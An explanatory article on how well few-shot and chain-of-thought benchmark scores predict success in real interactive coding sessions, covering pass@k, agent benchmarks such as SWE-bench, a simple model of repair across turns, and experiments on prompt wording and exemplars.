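# Few-shot chain-of-thought benchmarks and interactive use: what the scores say about real coding and reasoning sessions

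## What a few-shot benchmark item and a coding session each contain

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Researchers compare such models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Many of the best-known scores in mathematics and programming come from tests in which the model receives a few solved examples and one complete question, then produces one answer that a program marks right or wrong. Software developers instead give the same models an incomplete request, run the code that comes back, say what is wrong with it, add something they forgot and keep the parts they like.

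How useful a few-shot benchmark score is for judging coding sessions depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. A high score might mean that users will usually get what they need, or only that one model will serve them better than another, or that people will get more done with the model than without it. These are separate claims, since a model can outperform all its rivals without saving anyone time.

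### One item, from prompt to grade

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) illustrates the format with school arithmetic. The prompt (the text given to the model) opens with a problem and its worked solution. The problem asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. In the solution, 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. A solved example like this is called an exemplar, and a prompt with a few exemplars is called a few-shot prompt. Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand and put the same eight before every question in four of the five mathematics benchmarks they used.

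The test question comes next: if a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more, how many does it have? The model follows the pattern of the exemplars and writes out its steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer: 23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9, the answer is 9. When the exemplars show only answers, the model in the same illustration outputs 27. A script then extracts the final number, tidies its format, and marks the item correct only if the number matches a stored answer. The score is the share of items marked correct.

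The script grades only the last line, not the reasoning before it. Wei and colleagues read the reasoning behind 50 correct answers from LaMDA, a Google model, and found that two had reached the right number by coincidence.

The format is old for this field. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) popularized few-shot prompting with GPT-3, typically with 10 to 100 examples in the prompt. It called the version with one example one-shot and the version with only an instruction zero-shot. The examples are text for the model to continue and do not train it. Chain-of-thought prompting came two years later, and at the time it helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Current reasoning models write out long reasoning without an example to copy.

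The questions often come from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that each take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues published the set in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), when language models did poorly on them. They estimated from the trend in their results, naively by their own account, that a model trained on the problems would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives a score of 93.0% for a model with 552 billion parameters, before any training as an assistant.

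### Code, tests and repeated attempts

Two code benchmarks use unit tests instead of a stored answer. These are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the output. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Each prompt gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a short description, and the model writes the rest. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which has 974 short Python tasks whose reference solutions have a median length of five lines. Its usual prompt contains three exemplars, a task description of about one sentence, and the three tests that the code must pass.

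HumanEval has no exemplars, and MBPP's exemplars show code without reasoning, so strictly speaking neither is a few-shot chain-of-thought test. Like GSM8K, though, both consist of complete questions that are answered without conversation and graded automatically.

Models produce different code on different attempts, so Chen and colleagues report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. For a problem with n attempts, of which c pass, the estimate is

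pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. Take 10 attempts of which 3 pass. For k = 1 the fraction is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5 there are 21 ways to draw five failures and 252 ways to draw any five, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

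The 0.92 is the success rate of a user who tries five times only if the user can tell which attempt works. Chen and colleagues come close to overlooking this condition when they write that drawing many samples approximates the iteration and bug fixing of real programming. In their own experiment, at least one of 100 attempts passed the unit tests for 77.5% of problems. Choosing the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability solved 44.5%. A user without tests is closer to the second situation.

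The five attempts also start from the same prompt, and no information passes between them. If the prompt leaves out a requirement, the model has to guess it every time, whereas in a conversation the user can supply it in the second message. Austin and colleagues let people give a model up to four one-sentence hints on each of 50 MBPP problems. The share solved rose from 30% to 55% after one hint and to over 65% after four, and one hint helped more than five independent attempts. The people could read the tests, so their hints carried knowledge that an ordinary user may not have. The model also dates from 2021, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about today's models. Users can still supply missing information in later messages, but relying on earlier turns can also cause problems. The same model rarely coped when someone asked it to go back to an earlier version of its code.

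### The same task as an item and as a session

Suppose a shop has a customer list with duplicates in it. As a benchmark item in the style of HumanEval, the problem might look like this:

```python
def merge_customers(records):
    """Return one record per customer.
    Two records belong to the same customer if their
    email addresses match, ignoring upper and lower case.
    Keep the record with the latest "updated" date.
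    Sort the result by email address.
    """
```

The model writes the function body. The tests might pass in two records for the same address, capitalized differently, and check that the function returns one record with the later date. The description contains everything the model needs, and the tests produce a grade within a few seconds.

In an invented session about the same list, tidier than most real ones, a developer writes that the customer export is full of duplicates and asks for code to merge them. She doesn't say what counts as a duplicate. The model writes a function that merges records with the same email address, which happens to be exactly what the benchmark required. She runs it, checks the output and notices that it has merged a married couple who share an email address into one person. In her second message, she adds that the names must match as well, allowing for small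 differences in spelling. The model's new version calls a function named `fuzzy_match` from pandas, a Python library for tables, but pandas has no such function. Researchers call a confident false statement of this kind a hallucination.

In her third message, she pastes in the error and gets code that runs but, unlike the first version, no longer matches addresses that differ only in capitalization. She corrects that in her fourth message. By now she has seen enough odd cases to distrust automatic merging altogether, so in her fifth she asks instead for a list of suspected duplicates for a colleague to check, with nothing deleted. The model writes it, and she fixes the date format by hand and keeps the result.

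She rejected the first response, which would pass every test in the benchmark item, and kept the last, which would fail. Her standard of success changed during the work, partly because she learned what she wanted from the early output.

The information differs too, because benchmark builders deliberately remove ambiguity. Austin and colleagues told their problem writers to be concrete enough that a programmer could write the code without asking for clarification. Some descriptions were vague anyway, so the team edited a subset for clarity and repaired faulty tests. Of the 100 problems that appear in both versions, their largest model solved 63 before the edits and 79 after. The developer with the customer list, by contrast, left out the rule about couples because she didn't know she needed it until she saw the output.

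The most obvious difference is that the benchmark item includes no feedback, while the session included an error message and several complaints. A less obvious difference is where the earlier answers come from. In a few-shot prompt, they are correct answers that somebody chose in advance. By the fourth turn of the session, they were the model's own, including one that used a function that doesn't exist and one with a missing step. Good exemplars can raise a score, but it's not obvious that a record of failed attempts does the same.

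The developer ran the code, spotted the couple, noticed the lost capitals and fixed the dates. Pass@k doesn't measure any of this work. An estimate of how much time the model saves has to include the time the developer spent on it, and the completed task can't be credited entirely to the model.

### Agent benchmarks close part of the gap

Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) already argued in *InterCode* that code benchmarks are too static. They objected that a model given one attempt cannot recover from a typo, that it never sees its code run, and that a person has little room to step in. They turned MBPP and two other datasets into loops in which a model writes code, sees what happens when it runs, and tries again. This addresses the first two objections but leaves the person out by design, because they wanted a test that needs minimal human intervention.

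Larger agent benchmarks follow the same pattern. A coding agent is a model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps, using tools and instructions supplied by software called the scaffold. The best-known benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), contains 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each task gives the model an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the whole codebase as it stood before the repair. The model must produce a patch, a set of edits to the code. The patch must pass tests that failed before the human repair, without breaking tests that already passed.

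These tasks are much larger than the word problem about the cafeteria's apples. The reference patches change 1.7 files on average, in codebases of about 438,000 lines. The agent gets feedback from every command it runs and has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. In those two respects, a benchmark run resembles a coding session.

In the other respects, a SWE-bench task resembles a GSM8K item. The model gets the full issue text, 195 words on average, at the start. The text doesn't change, and the model can't ask anyone to clarify it. The tests are fixed in advance, and no one edits the patch before it is graded. Tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular 500-task subset, resemble GSM8K items even more. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the subset as a more reliable version checked by people. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*,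 explain that three annotators judged each candidate task for clarity and fair tests, and that this filter removed over two-thirds of them. They argue that this left a biased sample of real work, in which someone has already written the issue clearly and the solution is unambiguous. About 90% of the tasks are fixes that an experienced engineer could make in under an hour.

The scaffold also affects the score considerably. Claude 3.7, a 2025 model, went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. So even a score for complete tasks measures a model together with its tools, and a developer may well have different tools.

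Agents have since become very good at these tasks. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5% on the Verified subset, according to a table in R&D World (2026). That subset is easier than the full set, but the difference in difficulty is much smaller than the gap between those scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had already recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro because the Verified tasks had increasingly leaked into training data. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI later reported that scores on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. These tasks are longer, but the model must still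 implement the feature, pass the new tests and break nothing.

### Where few-shot prompts remain in 2026

Few-shot prompts are now used mostly with base models. Laboratories first train a base model, which continues text and has had little training in following instructions. They then train it further to make the assistant that people use. Exemplars suit a base model because they show the task and the answer format without relying on an instruction.

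DeepSeek's report gives results for its base model and its released model in two tables that have no benchmark in common. The base model gets eight exemplars on GSM8K, four on the harder mathematics set MATH, three on the code benchmark BigCodeBench and none on HumanEval. The released model's tests include several agent benchmarks run in scaffolds. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) likewise scores a small base model with four exemplars on GSM8K and none on HumanEval. *Features as Rewards* (2026) follows the same convention, which it takes from Google's Gemma 3. Its protocol for base models uses few-shot prompts without chat formatting, and its protocol for assistants uses zero-shot prompts with chat formatting.

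Not all papers follow this convention. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tests base models on GSM8K without exemplars, after training that mixes in instructions and conversations early. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) uses no exemplars for GSM8K and three for MBPP. *MobileMoE* (2026) gives eight chain-of-thought exemplars even to its instruction-trained models, with their thinking mode switched off. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore not be comparable. *Motif 3* (2026) reports its base-model results without a direct comparison for that reason.

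A developer choosing a tool will therefore often find that a few-shot score in a 2026 report belongs to a model that nobody outside the laboratory chats with. Agent scores are closer to the product, and the claims based on them are bolder. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the released model, based on its benchmark results, as capable of completing over 95% of real-world tasks. The agent tasks behind that figure may be long and hard, but a benchmark whose tasks are fully specified at the start would not measure how the model handles a user who changes their mind.

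## When a one-prompt score could predict how a session goes

A benchmark score might support three claims, which we call level, ranking and benefit. If a model solves 80% of the problems, the level claim is that about 80% of a developer's sessions with it will end in working code. The ranking claim is only that the model will work better for her than one that scores 70%. The benefit claim compares working with the model to working without it.

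Scores never exactly match session success rates, so they can be close enough to those rates for most purposes and still rank models in the wrong order. For example, two models that score 81% and 80% might succeed in 79% and 82% of sessions. Scores can also rank models correctly but be far from the success rates. Models that score 90% and 70% might succeed in only 50% and 30% of sessions.

Machine learning benchmarks often rank models correctly even when their scores don't predict performance elsewhere. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives an example from ImageNet, a set of photographs that dominated image recognition research. Researchers built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order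 as on ImageNet, though accuracy figures often fail to carry over even between similar datasets. But ImageNot is still a static test, and switching image datasets is a much smaller change than moving from a single prompt to a conversation.

Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Interactive Benchmarks*, using a test with several rounds. A model gets a vague description of a web page, writes the code, and asks one yes/no question per round about how its version compares with a hidden screenshot. A second model writes the description, answers the questions and scores the result. When the team replaced the second model with a different one, Grok 4.1 Fast's score fell from 57.2 to 31.3 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 54.5 to 30.8, but the four models in the comparison kept their order.

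A user's benefit from a model also depends on how well the user does alone, which level and ranking leave out. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and a model solve a task together. On the project's web page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the team's performance is f(K, L), where K is the model's computing budget and L is minutes of human time. HumanEval measures f(K, 0), the model's performance without a person. The user's gain is f(K, L) − f(0, L), the team's performance minus the user's performance alone, and HumanEval measures neither.

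In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) had 45 students and recent graduates each attempt two programming tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The model alone passed 0.67% of tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and people with the model passed 31.11%. The model raised people's success rate by about 12 percentage points, even though it would have seemed useless for these tasks judged by its own score. The case is extreme by design, because the team kept a task template only if their baseline model solved at most 5% of its versions. It shows that a model can help people with tasks it rarely solves alone, but not how often this happens.

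A model can perform well without helping its user. One that gets a one-line fix right 99% of the time saves no time for a developer who can type the line just as fast. A higher-ranked model can even help less. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Bansal and colleagues in which maximizing a system's own accuracy could make the human–AI team worse, because people struggled to predict what a more complex model would do.

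### A simple model of repair

A short formula shows how a session could reverse a ranking. The numbers here are illustrations, not measurements.

Let p be the probability that the first attempt works. After a failure, the user notices with probability d, and the model then repairs the code with probability r. Each further turn therefore fixes a failure with probability dr. For the code to be still broken after T turns, the first attempt has to fail and so do all T − 1 chances of repair, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − dr)^(T−1). The probability of success within T turns is the rest:

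S(T) = p + (1 − p)[1 − (1 − dr)^(T−1)]

Suppose model A has p = 0.70 and dr = 0.10, while model B has p = 0.60 and dr = 0.40.

| Turns | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

A would lead B by 10 points on a benchmark with one attempt per problem. After one round of feedback, B is ahead, and after four turns it leads by 13 points. A would need a dr of about 0.34 to match B after four turns.

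Under the same formula, the benchmark ranking is safe if dr is the same for both models. The one with the higher p always stays ahead, although its lead shrinks. With dr = 0.30 for both, A's 10-point lead falls to about 3 points after four turns. The level claim is less safe, because any chance of repair puts S(T) above p. In real use, however, p may be lower than on the benchmark because the developer's first message leaves things out, and this would lower S(T).

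The product dr doesn't show whether a difference comes from the user or the model. A and B might each repair half of the errors users point out (r = 0.5), while users notice 20% of A's errors and 80% of B's. That could happen if A writes long, dense functions that fail silently and B writes short ones that crash with a clear message. A developer with a thorough set of tests would notice every failure from either model. Then dr would be 0.5 for both, and A would again score higher, at 0.96 against 0.95. So the same two models can rank differently for different users.

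### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that users who miss an error can look again on the next turn. A real user who thinks the code works will probably stop. If every missed error ends the session, and d and r are the same as in the silent-failure example, A reaches 0.73 after four turns and B reaches 0.85, so B still wins, but by less than when users can look again.

Revision can also break working code. In the session about the customer list, the model lost the rule about capital letters while fixing something else. Suppose a user keeps asking for changes, and each further turn breaks working code with probability 0.10. With the original dr values, B rises to about 0.78 after four turns, while A falls from 0.70 to 0.60, so the one-prompt score is now too high for A.

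Errors aren't independent across turns either. A model that misunderstands a problem is likely to misunderstand it again. *CentaurEval* has an example, though from repeated attempts rather than conversation. Claude Sonnet 4, with a researcher stepping in only for procedural failures, passed 2.89% of tasks in one attempt and 4.22% within ten. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, it would have passed about 25% within ten. Most of the tasks were too hard for it. The same could be true of repairs. If B can never repair half of its failures and repairs the other half with probability 0.80 per turn, its average repair rate on the second turn is still 0.40, but four turns take it only to 0.80 instead of 0.91, barely ahead of A.

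Finally, S(T) counts a success on the fourth turn the same as a success on the first. A developer who spends six minutes per turn reading, testing and replying has used 24 minutes by the end of the fourth turn. If she could have written the code herself in 20 minutes, S(T) still counts the session as a success, even though it took her four minutes longer.

### The case for the cheap score

One-prompt scores are still useful because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them. A laboratory can run the same problems on every version of a model, so a change in the score can't come from a change in the questions. Sessions with people are much harder to control because users differ in skill and learn as they go. Kulveit and colleagues want far more testing of human–AI teams, but they would still use standalone benchmarks for basic screening. They would use cheaper substitutes for team tests while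 a design is changing, and save real participants for systems close to release.

A stronger argument is that p and r probably have a common cause. Finding the bug in a failed attempt takes much the same knowledge as avoiding it. If general ability raises both, the model with the higher score is also better at repair, and the formula ranks the models in the same order as their scores.

Benchmarks tend to agree with one another, as we would expect from this argument. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a single capability number per model to 1,324 scores from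 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Those are mostly correlations between tests without users, so they support the common cause only indirectly. The web-page test by Yue and colleagues is more direct because it compares scores after one round and after twenty. Kimi K2 had the lowest final score and gained almost nothing from the extra rounds, going from 48.9 to 49.0. GPT-5 mini rose from 54.6 to 57.6 and Grok from 53.2 to 57.1. Both started higher than Kimi K2 and gained more, and the order of the three stayed the same. But Grok gained more than GPT-5 mini and nearly caught up, so a larger difference in gains could reverse a ranking. Measurements of real use are needed to find out whether models differ in repair as much as A and B do, and whether their rankings change.

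### Why near-equals are harder to rank

A high correlation between benchmark scores and session success can coexist with poor advice about which of two good models to pick. Suppose that a benchmark score equals a model's session success rate plus an unrelated error, typically 5 points in size. If σₛ is the spread (standard deviation) of session success among the models and σₑ the spread of the errors, the correlation is

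σₛ / √(σₛ² + σₑ²)

The correlation is 0.97 across a mix of weak and strong models with a spread of 20 points, but 0.37 among leading models with a spread of 2 points. It drops even though the benchmark is equally inaccurate in both cases, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. This matters here because few people choose between this year's best model and a weak one from 2022.

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) used data from dozens of benchmarks and found that pairs that agreed well over a wide range of models agreed less over models of adjacent rank. The top three models were almost never the same across benchmarks. Comparing only a few models made the problem worse, and the correlation between two popular chat rankings ran from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were included. Epoch AI warns that its own figures have the same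 problem, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effects of changes in a company, and compares 12 models' ranking on the benchmark with their ranking on real changes. The rank correlation is 0.92, and the same five models lead both lists. But the model labelled Sonnet ranks second on the benchmark and fifth on real changes, where the fourth- to eighth-place models have nearly identical scores. Someone could rely on the benchmark to rule out the worst models, but it would help much less in choosing among the top five.

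The extreme case is a saturated benchmark, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines as one where the leading models are close to the ceiling and their scores no longer separate them reliably. By the paper's index, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The usual approximation for the standard error of a score s on n problems is √(s(1 − s)/n). On HumanEval's 164 problems, the 3-point gap between a model at 95% and a model at 98% is smaller than the 95% margin of error for the difference, which is about 4 points if the errors are independent. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) includes comparisons in which both models got at least 171 of 180 answers right and differed by one correct answer.

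A saturated benchmark can still show how well a model does the task it tests. Akhtar and colleagues point out that when scores reach the ceiling of a valid test, models may have mastered the task. A developer can reasonably expect a model with 98% on HumanEval to write short, fully described functions correctly, but she can't use that score to choose between it and a model with 97%. If the two differ in her sessions, the difference probably comes from things HumanEval doesn't measure, such as how well they repair code and how easily she can spot their mistakes.

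### Construct validity and external validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem in testing personality, which nobody can observe directly. They use the term construct validity for how well a test score reflects what the test is meant to measure. External validity is how well a finding holds outside the setting that produced it. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* argues that machine-learning researchers have studied external validity too little, even though they and their models' users expect or hope that success on one dataset will carry over to others for the same task.

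HumanEval probably has good construct validity as a test of writing short functions from complete descriptions. Whether that skill predicts success in a session is a question of external validity. But if a company presents the score as a measure of "coding ability", construct validity becomes a problem too, because coding ability includes finding a bug that a user has described badly.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, make this kind of distinction for GSM8K. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people use its results as evidence of logical reasoning. They also note that models do significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the originals have leaked into training data. If so, the score doesn't reliably show a model's level even in school mathematics, with or without a user involved.

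A review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, which excluded tests that companies published on their own, found that 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. A developer would need that comparison before using a score to predict how her own sessions will go.

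## Experiments that change only the prompt

The developer with the duplicate customers made her request without first typing three solved problems or telling the model to reason step by step. If a benchmark score depends heavily on such additions, it's a poor guide to her sessions, even ignoring the effect of feedback. Researchers can measure how much the score depends on them by giving a model the same tasks several times and changing only the exemplars, the wording or the instruction to reason.

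### Where written reasoning raised scores

The first chain-of-thought prompts used hand-written exemplars, but *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) soon showed that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could produce the same kind of reasoning without exemplars. Many papers then reported gains from one version or the other.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 of those papers. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all other categories, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8. The team's own tests of 14 models showed the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and almost none on commonsense questions. Few-shot and zero-shot versions of the prompt performed similarly. On MMLU,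 a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

Sprague and colleagues explain this by splitting a problem into planning (turning the text into equations, for example) and execution (solving them). Written reasoning helped mainly with execution, and models did better still when they wrote only the plan and a separate program carried it out. Part of a large chain-of-thought gain on GSM8K therefore comes from calculations that a developer's coding agent can do by running a program.

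### The gain depends on what counts as a direct answer

A chain-of-thought gain is the difference between a model's score with chain-of-thought prompting and its score when asked to answer directly, and the direct-answer score is hard to measure. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer.

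The researchers measured the direct answer in two ways. They first asked the model for the final answer without any working. They then wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after 16 tokens, the word pieces that models read and write. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, gained 2.7 points from chain of thought on 398 competition mathematics questions by the first measure and 16.0 by the second. The gains differed because, under the first measure, the model wrote long answers to 79% of the questions despite being instructed not to.

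The 16 points are an estimate of how much written reasoning helps this model, and the 2.7 points are what the instruction adds. The second number matters more to developers because they don't cut the model off after a few words, so they get most of the reasoning even without asking for it.

Among 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the choice of measure also changed which model gained more from chain of thought in about one in five pairs. The model that gains more doesn't necessarily score higher.

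### What exemplars contribute

Exemplars could raise a score by demonstrating a way of reasoning, clarifying the task, or just showing the answer format the grader expects. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* made an early attempt to separate these effects by using exemplars from the wrong subject. Worked common-sense examples substantially improved results on algebra problems when both were multiple choice, but helped much less with arithmetic problems that called for a number. The common-sense examples contain no algebra to copy, so much of the improvement on algebra probably came from the shared format. The step-by-step sentence with no examples did better in both cases.

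Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that answer format affected the grading of GSM8K. All their prompts told the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box, using mathematical markup. Popular grading scripts ignored the box and took the last number in the reply, so they would mark a correct boxed answer wrong if any other number followed it. Under those scripts, prompts with eight exemplars scored higher than prompts with none. When the team graded all the prompts with a script corrected to read the box, exemplars generally made no difference to the scores of strong models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 versions, or lowered them slightly.

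The team also blanked out parts of the exemplars while using the old script. Accuracy fell when they replaced the questions with "xxx" and fell again when they replaced the solutions, but the exemplars still helped when only the phrase "So the answer is" remained. They stopped helping once that phrase was removed too. In a separate test, the largest Qwen2.5 model did about as well when half the words in its exemplars were noise. Solutions written by stronger models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, were better exemplars than the traditional ones but rarely beat using no exemplars.

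Weaker models (Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen-7B and the very small Llama 3.2 1B) did improve significantly with exemplars even under the corrected script, so they must have got more than formatting from the exemplars. This fits the 2022 results, which came from models that were weak by current standards.

Format can account for nearly an entire score. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, asked two OpenAI models to translate functions from Python to Java. With a plain request, GPT-4o scored 0% and the reasoning model o1-mini 8.5%. With one example in the prompt, they scored 77.6% and 80.3%. Without the example, the models had often written a complete Java class where the tests expected a single function. When GPT-4o translated from Java to Python, it scored 94.7% without an example and 94.4% with one. A developer who got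 the complete class would probably just use it, so the 0% greatly underestimates how often the model would satisfy her.

Newer models have this problem too. When Ariel and colleagues asked a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model for direct answers on GSM8K, about 81% of its replies gave the bare answer without the required box, and a strict grading script would have marked those replies wrong.

Exemplars can also lower a score if they leave out the reasoning. Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K questions before the test question, each with only its final answer. When the models could write as much as they liked, accuracy dropped by 5.67 points on average because they copied the short format and lost the benefit of reasoning. The share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. When the models had no room to reason, the same exemplars raised accuracy by 2.87 points. A user who types only the question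 may therefore do better than a few-shot score suggests, if the exemplars behind that score left out the reasoning.

### Coding tasks and reasoning models

Wang and colleagues also had the two models write the HumanEval functions and summarize existing code. The table gives the scores and the average time per problem. The HumanEval score is the share of problems solved, and the summary score is a grade from 1 to 5 given by another model.

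| Task | Prompt | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Plain | 90.4% (6.6 s) | 93.9% (9.6 s) |
| HumanEval | Chain of thought | 91.5% (15.8 s) | 94.1% (13.2 s) |
| Java summaries | Plain | 4.14 (1.3 s) | 4.23 (3.1 s) |
| Java summaries | Four exemplars | 4.19 (1.3 s) | 4.15 (4.0 s) |
| Java summaries | Chain of thought | 4.26 (6.8 s) | 3.98 (11.4 s) |
| Python summaries | Plain | 3.71 (1.3 s) | 4.12 (2.9 s) |
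| Python summaries | Four exemplars | 3.89 (1.4 s) | 4.00 (10.8 s) |
| Python summaries | Chain of thought | 4.31 (8.7 s) | 4.09 (13.2 s) |

With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o solved about two more of HumanEval's 164 problems but took more than twice as long. The gain for o1-mini was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI didn't let users make o1-mini write out its reasoning, so the researchers had to paste in reasoning from GPT-4o.

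For summaries in both languages, o1-mini led with the plain request and GPT-4o led with the chain-of-thought prompt, so a ranking made with one prompt may not hold for a developer who uses another. The differences are only tenths of a grade, on 250 functions per language, so they don't show that either model is generally better at summaries.

Format failures also affected the two models unequally. On HumanEval with the plain prompt, nearly 40% of the o1-mini answers marked wrong were ones the standard scripts couldn't process, while GPT-4o had no such failures. If all of those answers were otherwise correct, o1-mini would have scored about 96%, and its lead over GPT-4o would have been nearly 6 points instead of 3.5.

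OpenAI advised at the time that prompts for its reasoning models should be simple, and warned that few-shot prompts and instructions to think step by step might not help and could hurt performance (reproduced in *Towards AI-Native Software Engineering (SE 3.0)*, 2024). The results for o1-mini are mostly consistent with this advice, but it doesn't hold for every coding task. *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 prompting techniques on ten tasks with four models, including the reasoning model o3-mini. Exemplars chosen for their similarity to the problem worked best for o3-mini when it was translating code, detecting duplicated code and writing assertions, the checks inside a test.

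For assertions, similar exemplars raised the average score of the four models from 25.2 to 65.4. That score measures how closely the output's wording matches a reference answer, and similar exemplars show what the reference wording looks like, so part of the 40-point gain probably comes from matching the format again. A developer may well want that, since she'd like new tests to look like the old ones. But she doesn't have to type the examples if her coding agent can read the project's existing tests. For bug fixing, none of the 14 techniques beat a plain request on average.

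The effect also varies between families of models. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared older and newer models on 195 Python functions from real projects. Adding two examples to the prompt raised the average number solved from about 82 to 90 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only from about 83 to 85 for its successor, GPT-4o. Mistral-Large, also from 2024, still benefited substantially from the examples, going from about 79 to 89. Telling the models to think step by step slightly reduced the number each model solved.

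None of those six models is a reasoning model, and all are now old. *How to Ask the AI* (2026) includes somewhat newer ones (ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1). Plain prompts generally did best when the task was to write a script that draws a Christmas tree. The trial was very small and is weak evidence about larger coding tasks.

### Rewording and repetition

Many of these effects are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same test. Qwen2.5 7B solved 69, 74 and 75 of the 195 functions in three runs by Rudyk and colleagues with an identical plain prompt. GPT-4o solved 43.6% of the tasks in their experiment, but 51.6% when an earlier team gave it the same tasks and the same few-shot prompts. That 8-point gap is about six times as large as the effect of the exemplars on GPT-4o in the newer experiment. The cause could be a different version of the model or a limit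 that Rudyk and colleagues placed on answer length.

A stable average can also hide many changes in individual answers. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions wrong without exemplars and 182 wrong with eight. Only 91 of the errors were the same, so the exemplars changed the outcome of about 14% of the questions. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know a model's average accuracy, but a developer with one particular problem can't assume that the model will solve it regardless of how she phrases it.

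Ariel and colleagues tested rewording more systematically, with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates that differed in phrasing and layout. Any two templates agreed on which of two models gained more from chain of thought for 92% to 96% of model pairs, so most surface changes mattered little. However, rewording only the sentence that asked for the final answer reversed 13% of pairs on GSM8K, but only 1% when the models had no room to reason. That wording mattered mostly because it changed how often a model reasoned before answering.

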